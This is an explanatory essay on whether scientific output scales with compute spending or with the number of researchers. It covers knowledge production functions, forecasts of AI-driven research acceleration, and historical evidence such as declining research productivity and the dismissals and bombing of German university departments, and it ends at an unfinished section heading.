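# Does scientific output scale with compute spending or with the number of researchers?

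## What the question asks and why forecasters care

Scientific output is the new knowledge that research produces, such as theorems, measurements, drugs and algorithms. It depends on people, equipment, money and the findings of earlier research. For most of the history of science, people were the most important input, and a country that wanted more science trained and hired more scientists. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from the AI company Google DeepMind, that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold over the past half-century, but that scientific progress has slowed despite this growth.

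AI systems can read papers, write code and propose hypotheses, and whoever can pay for more computer chips can run more of these systems. If they can do research themselves, scientific output might come to scale with the amount of computing power bought, which can grow far faster than a workforce.

### The two inputs

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts as a researcher every professional who designs or oversees research and development (R&D), so company engineers and R&D managers count alongside university scientists. Statisticians usually count researchers in full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, defines as the hours actually spent on R&D divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A lecturer who spends half the working week on research therefore counts as half a researcher. Research labour is a broader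 term that covers the thinking and work that go into research, whether people or AI systems do it.

Compute means computing power, measured in operations (single arithmetic steps) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Compute spending is the money paid for it.

Output "scales with" an input if adding more of that input, while the others stay fixed, keeps raising output. Economists express the strength of the link as an output elasticity: the percentage rise in output when one input rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the input doubles output. At 0.5, it takes four times the input to double output, and near 0 further additions do next to nothing. The condition that the other inputs stay fixed is the hard part in practice. Researchers, chips and budgets have all grown together over the past decade, and from that alone nobody can tell which of them did the work. (Output is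 also hard to measure, since a count of papers is a poor count of discoveries.)

Spending and physical compute grow at different rates because chips deliver more performance per dollar over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The gains come in jumps as buyers move to a new generation. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of them.

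The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, that spending buys roughly 150% more compute each year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Prices can also rise temporarily. The same analysis reports that the hourly rent of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026 as supply tightened. A university renting chips on a fixed budget would have lost nearly a quarter of its hours.

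The answer to the title question depends on whether we measure compute spending or the amount of compute. Suppose a laboratory's output rises by 10% in a year when its compute spending grows by 70% and its compute by 150%, with no change in staff. The output elasticity is then about 0.18 with respect to spending and 0.10 with respect to compute, so anyone quoting an elasticity has to say which of the two it refers to.

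When AI systems do the research, how much AI work a dollar buys also matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from a group at MIT that includes Neil Thompson, finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The decline is partly due to better chips, but also to more efficient algorithms and market forces such as competition among sellers.

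### Three roles of compute in research

Compute enters research in three ways, and the question has a different answer for each.

The oldest role of compute in science is as an instrument for simulation and data analysis. Between 2019 and 2021, DeepMind worked with the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, training the AI controller in a simulation of the reactor. DeepMind's AlphaFold has filled a free database with 200 million predicted protein structures. Griffin and colleagues point out that determining a single structure by x-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000.

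When compute serves as a scientific instrument, it lets a scientist do more in a day, but someone still has to decide what to study. Griffin and colleagues also expect that simulations will often guide physical experiments rather than replace them. Output should therefore rise with compute for a time and then flatten, unless the number of people asking questions and the number of laboratories testing predictions also grow. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) offers some evidence that the instrument helps, reporting a strong correlation between using AI and supercomputers together and producing research that is both highly novel and highly influential. But the article warns that access to these machines is concentrated in a handful of countries, elite institutions and private firms. Such groups might well have done striking work anyway.

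AI researchers test an idea for a better training method by training trial models, and the compute this takes is called experiment compute. Training compute goes into a model that people will actually use, and inference compute runs finished models. Experiments take a large share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half R&D and half inference, and Epoch earlier estimated that most of the company's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The pace of research tends to depend on whichever is scarcer, ideas or the chips to test them. A company with ten good ideas and enough chips to test two would gain a great deal from more chips, while a company with idle chips would gain more from another good researcher.

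Compute's newest role is to run AI systems that act as researchers. Inference compute used this way supplies research labour, so scientific output could in principle grow with compute while the number of people stays the same. Whether it does depends on how good the systems' work is, and on steps that more thinking cannot speed up, such as a long clinical trial. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated growth in the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

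The same chip can serve in any of these roles on different days. Much of the world's stock is used for other work, such as running chatbots or ranking advertisements, so industry totals are only a loose guide to how much compute research receives.

### AI-assisted and AI-driven research

In AI-assisted research, people still choose and direct the work, and AI makes each of them more productive, so output still depends on the number of people. A typical case is a postdoc who uses a language model to search the literature, write code and edit drafts. About one in three postdocs used language models for these tasks by late 2024, according to Griffin and colleagues.

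In AI-driven research, AI systems do most of the work, so running more of them can increase output without adding people. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one such system, from the company Edison Scientific. A person gives Kosmos an open-ended objective and a dataset. It then works for up to 12 hours, repeating a cycle of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation, and reports its findings. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. A person still sets the objective, so "AI-driven" is a matter of degree, but one person could start a great many runs.

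In mathematics, it can be harder to say whether research is AI-driven. Suppose a mathematician picks an open problem worth solving, gives it to a model and gets back a proof. The model solved the problem, but it will produce nothing further until somebody picks another. One way to classify such a case is to ask what would stop the number of results from growing a hundredfold. If mathematicians have long lists of good problems ready and software can check the proofs, the limit is the number of chips. If good problems are scarce, or people must understand every proof before anyone can build on it, the limit is the number of mathematicians.

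Some mathematicians already use AI in their research. Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August the share was 25%, and 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to disclose AI use, but crediting AI with a substantial contribution is a significant admission for an author.

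AI-assisted and AI-driven research lead to different forecasts. AI assistance multiplies the research labour of a given staff by some factor, known as the labour uplift. Suppose AI tools triple every researcher's output and then stop improving. Total output triples, then grows at the pace of the workforce again. With AI-driven research, the growth rate itself can change, because the number of researchers no longer limits it.

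### Ten years of growth in each input

Forecasters care about this question because scientific output affects many other things they try to predict, including new medicines, productivity and AI progress. Their forecasts for the coming decades would differ greatly depending on whether output scales with compute spending or with the number of researchers.

The number of researchers worldwide grew by 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, according to UNESCO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The number per million people rose from 1,141 to 1,486, which brought the total to about 12 million. Growth was 5.7% a year in eastern and south-eastern Asia and 2.9% in Europe and Northern America. Spending on R&D rose by 4.9% a year after inflation, so spending per researcher hardly changed. Part of the growth in researchers came from research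 taking a larger share of jobs. In the average OECD country, researchers rose from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024. That share is still low enough that it can keep rising for a long time, but not forever, and training a researcher takes years.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. The installed stock of chips has grown faster than recent sales, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 on an earlier Epoch AI estimate, because that period includes the 2023 surge.

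The table extends these rates for ten years, under the artificial assumption that output rises in exact proportion to one input and does not depend on the others. In the middle row, chip spending stays at today's level and only performance per dollar improves.

| Input that output follows | Growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worldwide | 4.4% | 1.5 times today's |
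| AI compute sold, with flat spending on chips | 49% | about 54 times today's |
| AI compute sold, on the recent trend | 150% | about 9,500 times today's |

The bottom row is arithmetic, not a prediction. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Ten more years of 70% growth would multiply that by about 200, to nearly twice today's gross world product. Compute growth could run into limits much sooner. The leading AI companies have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot pass 100%. After that, Epoch AI calculates, quadrupling their compute every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

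The increase in the middle row is much smaller, but it extrapolates three years of data to ten. The uncertainty range around the 49% figure is 36% to 66% a year, which gives a 22-fold to 159-fold increase over the decade. At the 30% a year that Epoch AI uses as a longer-run rule of thumb, the increase is 14-fold.

Output doesn't have to rise in proportion to compute, either. *NOVA* (2026) presents a mathematical model of discovery by AI in which each discovery requires more compute than the one before, so discoveries grow exponentially but more slowly than compute. If the total compute needed rises with the square of the number of discoveries, a 9,500-fold increase in compute yields about 98 times as many discoveries.

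Even a weak link between compute and scientific output would matter, though, because compute is growing so much faster than the research workforce. If recent trends continue, ten years of compute growth at an output elasticity of 0.05 would add as much to output as ten years of workforce growth at an elasticity of 1. If spending on chips stayed flat, the compute elasticity would have to be about 0.11 to have the same effect.

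## How researchers and compute combine in models of discovery

Economists describe research with a knowledge production function, an equation that gives the rate of discovery from the research inputs and the existing stock of knowledge. Most forecasts of AI's effect on science use a version of one from the 1990s and differ mainly in what they put into it.

### From Romer to Jones

Let A stand for the stock of knowledge, which economists often measure by productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In Paul Romer's model of 1990, the knowledge gained per year is

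dA/dt = θ · A · L

where L is the number of researchers and θ (theta) is a constant for how productive they are. A appears on the right because many people can use an idea at once without using it up, so every researcher can build on the whole stock. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θL. A country that doubles its researchers should therefore double its growth rate permanently, and a steadily growing research workforce should make growth accelerate forever.

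Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. The modified model that economists now use has two exponents:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up when many people work at the same time. Two teams that race to the same result produce one discovery between them, so economists usually set λ below 1 and call the loss the "stepping on toes" effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries only about 32 times as fast. It also cites work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent loss occurs because the most able people go into research first, which lowers average ability as the workforce grows. Copies of an AI system would be equally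 able, so their λ would be closer to 1.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Romer's model has φ = 1. Between 0 and 1, knowledge still helps, but less than proportionally. Below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones. Whenever φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Steady growth then requires a growing workforce:

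growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of L / (1 − φ)

MacAskill and Moorhouse take φ = −1.4 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, productivity then grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

Nobody knows φ or λ precisely. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, cites one meta-analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a φ not far below 1, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Estimates differ partly because some economists measure output by patents and others by productivity, and some measure input by spending and others by headcount. Knowledge also has no natural unit, so a value of φ means little without the measure of A used to estimate it.

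### Adding compute to the equation

To include compute, we replace L with a function F that combines compute K and research labour L:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The simplest choice for F is the Cobb-Douglas form, named after the two men who introduced it:

F = K^w · L^(1−w)

The weight w is the output elasticity of F with respect to compute, and it stays the same however much compute there already is.

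That constancy is convenient but might be wrong, so economists also use a more general form with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [w · K^ρ + (1−w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and when it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other.

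Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Compute then rises tenfold while labour stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and F = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, about 3.2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and F = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², about 4.3. These differences are modest, but they become very large as compute rises further.

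| Compute, with labour fixed | F at σ = 0.5 | F at σ = 1 | F at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, F can never exceed 2, because more compute shrinks the term 0.5/K towards zero but leaves the labour term at 0.5, and 1/0.5 is 2. After the tenfold rise in compute, the output elasticity of compute falls from 0.5 to 0.09 at σ = 0.5 and rises from 0.5 to 0.76 at σ = 2. An elasticity measured in one laboratory today is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a large increase in compute, unless σ is close to 1.

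The pace of discovery rises less than F because of the exponent λ. With λ = 0.75, the tenfold increase in compute speeds up discovery 1.6 times at σ = 0.5, 2.4 times at σ = 1 and 3.0 times at σ = 2. The speed-up also fades. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's φ and σ = 1, a single permanent tenfold increase in compute eventually leaves the stock of knowledge about 43% higher than it would otherwise have been, and growing at the old rate.

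If researchers and compute keep growing at different rates, the growth rate of F approaches that of the slower-growing input when σ is below 1 and that of the faster-growing input when σ is above 1. At the recent growth rates of researchers and compute sold, these limits would be 4.4% and 150% a year. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weights, F would grow by about 62% a year.

### How much compute counts in AI-augmented research

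In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the elasticities from computer vision data. They collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard tests, image classification and object detection. For each model, they estimated the compute used and measured how much more accurate it was than the models researchers then used as a baseline. To measure the research team's "human capital", they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to turn the authors' track records into a single number that predicts citations and journal quality.

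When the two tests are pooled, 1% more compute was associated with improvements about 0.15% to 0.18% larger, and 1% more human capital with improvements 0.28% to 0.30% larger. A team with ten times the compute of an otherwise similar team would therefore improve on the baseline by a margin 40% to 50% larger. The two elasticities add up to less than 0.5, so a team with ten times as much of both would improve on the baseline by less than three times as much.

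In a competitive market, a company should divide its research budget in proportion to these elasticities. Across the models of Besiroglu and colleagues, that implies spending 29% to 44% on compute. Capital equipment takes 3% to 20% of research spending in most scientific and engineering fields at US universities. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that research using deep learning depends much more on capital than ordinary research does.

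This affects growth because more discoveries raise output, and part of the additional output pays for more computers. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if deep learning made all US research as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity growth would rise from its average of 1.2% a year since 1948 to between 2.1% and 2.4%. That would be a large acceleration, but growth would still be far from proportional to compute.

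They also estimated σ and got values very close to 1, but they used an approximation of the CES formula around σ = 1, which becomes less reliable as the true value moves away from 1. The human capital score has no natural unit, so doubling it is not the same as doubling the number of researchers. Image recognition also has plentiful labelled data and a clear measure of success. More compute would probably help less in a field where every data point takes a month in the laboratory.

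### When compute supplies the labour

So far, K and L have been separate things. If AI systems can do research, some compute turns into labour:

L = H + I/c

The number of AI researchers is I divided by c, where I is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. In AI-assisted research, L is instead the number of human researchers, H, multiplied by the labour uplift.

The added term removes the ceiling in the tenfold example. Suppose AI supplies 10% of research labour at the start and people supply the rest, with σ = 0.5, and that experiment compute and inference compute both rise tenfold. F then rises by a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8. A second tenfold increase multiplies F by another 6.2, and a third by 9.3. Once AI does nearly all the work, F grows in proportion to compute for any value of σ, because compute now supplies both inputs.

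Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates the number at 7 million, counting only work on tasks that AI could already do. It compares the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) that AI systems handle in a day with the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. Both figures count running programs, and the number that could do useful research might be much smaller.

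The AI workforce can grow even while spending stays flat, because the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

Better AI models add research labour that a count of researchers leaves out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, expresses effective AI labour as C^γ · K, where C is the capability of the AI models, K is inference compute and γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a 2026 note for METR, they call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

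Cheaper AI researchers do not bring more experiment compute with them, though. If c falls while experiment compute stays fixed, the tenfold example applies in reverse, with labour abundant and compute scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how fast AI research could go with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. With equal weights, the ceiling is about 6 times the current pace at σ = 0.71 and about 32 times at σ = 0.83. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. (For AI companies, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get results ranging from strict complements to substitutes.)

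Forethought's note argues that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while the forecasts extrapolate to changes by factors of thousands or millions. Over longer periods, firms also reorganise production around whatever is abundant, which raises σ. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. These seem like good reasons to distrust a low ceiling inferred from manufacturing data, but they give much weaker support for any particular value of σ in research.

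A constant λ may also be unrealistic for a huge AI workforce. It means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join it, because engineers have to identify, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. In AI research, many computations likewise cannot start until earlier ones finish.

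Coordination can hold back AI researchers too. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. After that, progress would depend on how quickly better tools for dividing up the work raise that number, a rate hardly anyone has measured.

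### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

The formula L = H + I/c treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. The model counts only inference compute.

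With σ below 1 between tasks, the human-only tasks limit the total. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

H / (1 − automated share)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ = 0.5 and half the tasks are automated, output can reach at most four times what people could produce alone. One doubling comes from people spending all their time on the remaining tasks, so each gets twice as much effort. The other comes from unlimited output on the automated tasks.

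Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. If AI and human labour both start at 1, research capacity starts at 2. If AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold increase in compute raises capacity only to 4.3, and another tenfold increase raises it to 5.5, close to the ceiling of 5.9. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the first tenfold increase raises capacity to 11, the sum of all AI and human labour. The return on compute therefore depends heavily on which tasks AI can do, and running more copies of the same model does not expand the range of tasks it can do.

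World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on automation, derives explosive growth from automating just 13% of tasks, but acknowledges that its assumption that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion rules out bottlenecks. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

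Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, a scenario forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of tasks AI can do, would both have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Both are needed because efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks only humans can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed AI workforce over more tasks.

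Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, and it must exceed 1 for the explosion to sustain itself. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The capability ratio is 3.45. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

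The 60% figure is the weakest part of the capability estimate. It comes from the spread of task lengths in METR's 96-task test set, whose creators had no reason to match the mix of tasks in real research. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges may be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

### Two forecasts from the same equation

In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model forecasts that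 AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

To check the model, they compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that better algorithms come from experiment compute alone. The forecast leaves out researchers because of that assumption.

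An appendix adds human researchers in Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of about two-thirds on labour. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because OpenAI's staff grows by only about 60% a year and because training compute still raises capability directly. But an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. METR's later data also suggest that compute may not be the only driver. Time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, even though OpenAI's compute, in Whitfill and colleagues' series, grew at a fairly steady rate between 2018 and 2025.

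MacAskill and Moorhouse use researchers as the only input and count AI systems as researchers. They estimate that the number of AI researchers of a given ability that available compute could run grows about 25-fold a year, with 10-fold coming from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more inference compute. Their conservative scenario begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, and assumes that AI research effort grows only 5-fold a year from then on. Over ten years, research effort rises about ten-million-fold. With λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4, this increase produces more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual rate. A century of progress in a decade would require only a 600-fold increase in research effort.

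The forecast relies on λ staying constant over that range. At λ = 0.75, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes discovery nearly 180,000 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version, credited to Trammell, in which each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress. In that version, the same increase makes discovery only about 13 times faster. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", particularly if ideas also get harder to find.

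Their equation also leaves out laboratories and instruments. Suppose we add a fixed stock of them, with the same weight as labour. Speeding up discovery tenfold at λ = 0.75 requires F to rise 21.5 times, which even unlimited AI labour can achieve only if σ is above about 0.82. Most of the range of economists' estimates lies below this. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design far better experiments, that simulations could replace some of them, and that society would have strong reasons to build more equipment. They add that mathematics and computer science could advance enormously even if medicine did not. These replies make some acceleration very likely, but a general technology explosion would still depend on how quickly the stock of equipment could grow.

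The two forecasts differ less than they appear to while compute is growing, because most of the 25-fold annual growth in AI researchers also comes from physical compute, through larger training runs and more chips for inference. They diverge if compute stops growing. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, better algorithms alone would still multiply the AI workforce by 2.5 each year, or by about 9,500 over a decade, which is more than the 600-fold increase they need. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, algorithmic progress slows towards zero if experiment compute is fixed, regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

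## Evidence from history: more scientists, lost scientists, lost laboratories and faster computers

Estimates of the exponents in these models have to come from historical data. Over the last century, research staffs grew enormously and computers became millions of times faster, usually in the same places and at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a few cases, though, war or accident removed one input and left the other mostly intact.

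### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

The number of researchers here is an estimate from R&D budgets. Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of men with a college degree to get the number of such people the money could have hired. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of chip density by this number. Growth held steady at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18, so productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. If the growth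 rate had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, chip density would have been growing by about 630% a year by 2014.

The size of the fall depends on which R&D spending is counted. The 2017 working paper gives a factor of 8 when each firm's budget is counted only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and 26 on a broader measure. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971. The baseline also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas (λ = 1). If λ is 0.75, the 18-fold fall shrinks but is still about 9-fold.

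Farming and medicine show the same pattern. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of yields with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which halves it every 14 years. It fell at a similar rate in medicine, where they measured output by the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat.

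So the number of researchers alone does not determine output. A thousand chip researchers in 1971 achieved far more percentage growth than a thousand in 2014, presumably because easier problems were still unsolved in 1971 (a low φ in the models).

This doesn't mean that compute determines output instead. The 18-fold rise already includes spending on computers, because dividing a budget by a wage counts a computer as the number of people its price would have hired. Researchers in 2014 also had vastly faster computers than researchers in 1971, yet chip density grew no faster. The data don't show whether the computers did little for chip research, or helped a great deal while ideas became harder to find even faster than the estimate implies.

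*Should-Read*, a commentary from the US economic policy institute Equitable Growth, raises the main objection, which is that constant exponential growth is an arbitrary benchmark. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. In absolute terms, each effective researcher in 2014 was therefore adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that they define an idea this way for convenience, and that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They defend the definition by arguing that percentage growth is what matters for living standards. The objection is a good one against the claim that researchers have become less productive in every sense, but headcount still doesn't explain output, because output per researcher changed enormously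 whether growth is measured in percentage or absolute terms.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

To measure the effects of researchers and equipment separately, we need events that changed one without the other. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses two such events from the history of German and Austrian universities.

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included university scientists. By 1940 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. Losses varied widely even between departments of the same university. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and none of its physicists. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments and missed others.

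Good departments attract both good scientists and money for laboratories, so simply comparing well-staffed departments with poorly staffed ones would be misleading. The Nazis, however, dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics. The bombs fell more or less at random within cities, since no Allied directive listed universities as targets and in 1941 only about a fifth of bombers got within five miles of their destination. Waldinger could therefore compare changes in output between departments that suffered a loss and those that did not. The data cover 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. They combine staff lists, publications in leading journals and damage reports from university archives.

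When a department lost 10% of its scientists, about one person in an average department, the loss cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a typical difference between departments in the same subject.) The effect was still there in 1980. Losing 10% of a department's buildings cut its output by only 0.05 standard deviations in 1950, and by 1961 the bombed departments had caught up. By 1970 they may have been slightly ahead, perhaps because reconstruction gave them better facilities.

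Waldinger's 2012 draft also estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' total number of papers in leading journals by about a third between 1933 and 1980, while bombing reduced it by 5.7% between 1944 and 1980.

These results are strong evidence that scientists matter, but weaker evidence that their number does, because the dismissed scientists were unusually good. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of their profession but received 64% of all citations to its pre-1933 papers. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, several times the effect of losing a typical one. Smaller staffs explain only part of the lasting decline. Departments that lost stars also hired weaker scientists afterwards, since stars attract other successful scientists. Adding 10% more researchers of average ability would probably raise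 output by much less than the dismissals lowered it.

The estimate for buildings also has problems. Waldinger's first observation after the bombing is from 1950, when universities had had five years to rebuild. The difference between the two effects just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in that year (p = 0.097), though it is clear in later years. The departments that were later bombed had also been gaining on the others during the 1930s, whereas the method depends on the two groups having been on similar paths.

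Even if the estimate is right, buildings in the 1940s are a poor guide to compute today. The bombed departments recovered because people rebuilt them, so their recovery shows that universities could replace lost facilities within about 15 years, but not how science would have fared without them. A mathematician can also keep working in a borrowed room, whereas nobody can train a large AI model without chips. Nor could a laboratory do any of its researchers' thinking for them. Finally, the forecasts concern increases in compute by factors of hundreds or thousands, while the bombing data show only the effect of losing some facilities, and no university in 1950 could have bought a hundred times as many laboratories.

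### Equipment that money can replace

The kind of equipment makes a large difference. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods, break-ins and other disasters at research institutions since 1980. They compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 scientists elsewhere who had similar careers and publication records. After a disaster, the average laboratory head published 16% fewer papers, with no sign of recovery 20 years later. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage kept up their output, so wider trouble at the institution probably didn't cause the drop.

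Scientists suffered lasting losses when they lost specialised equipment and materials that they had developed themselves. In 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again from suppliers, recovered within two years. This fits Waldinger's results, because a university department can buy new equipment and hire people who bring new projects, while an individual scientist has to start again.

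AI chips are generic equipment in this sense. A laboratory that lost its chips could buy or rent others if it had the money, and should recover quickly. Chips are therefore a poor source of lasting advantage for any one laboratory, but we can't infer from this how much output would rise if every laboratory had more of them.

### Ukraine since 2022

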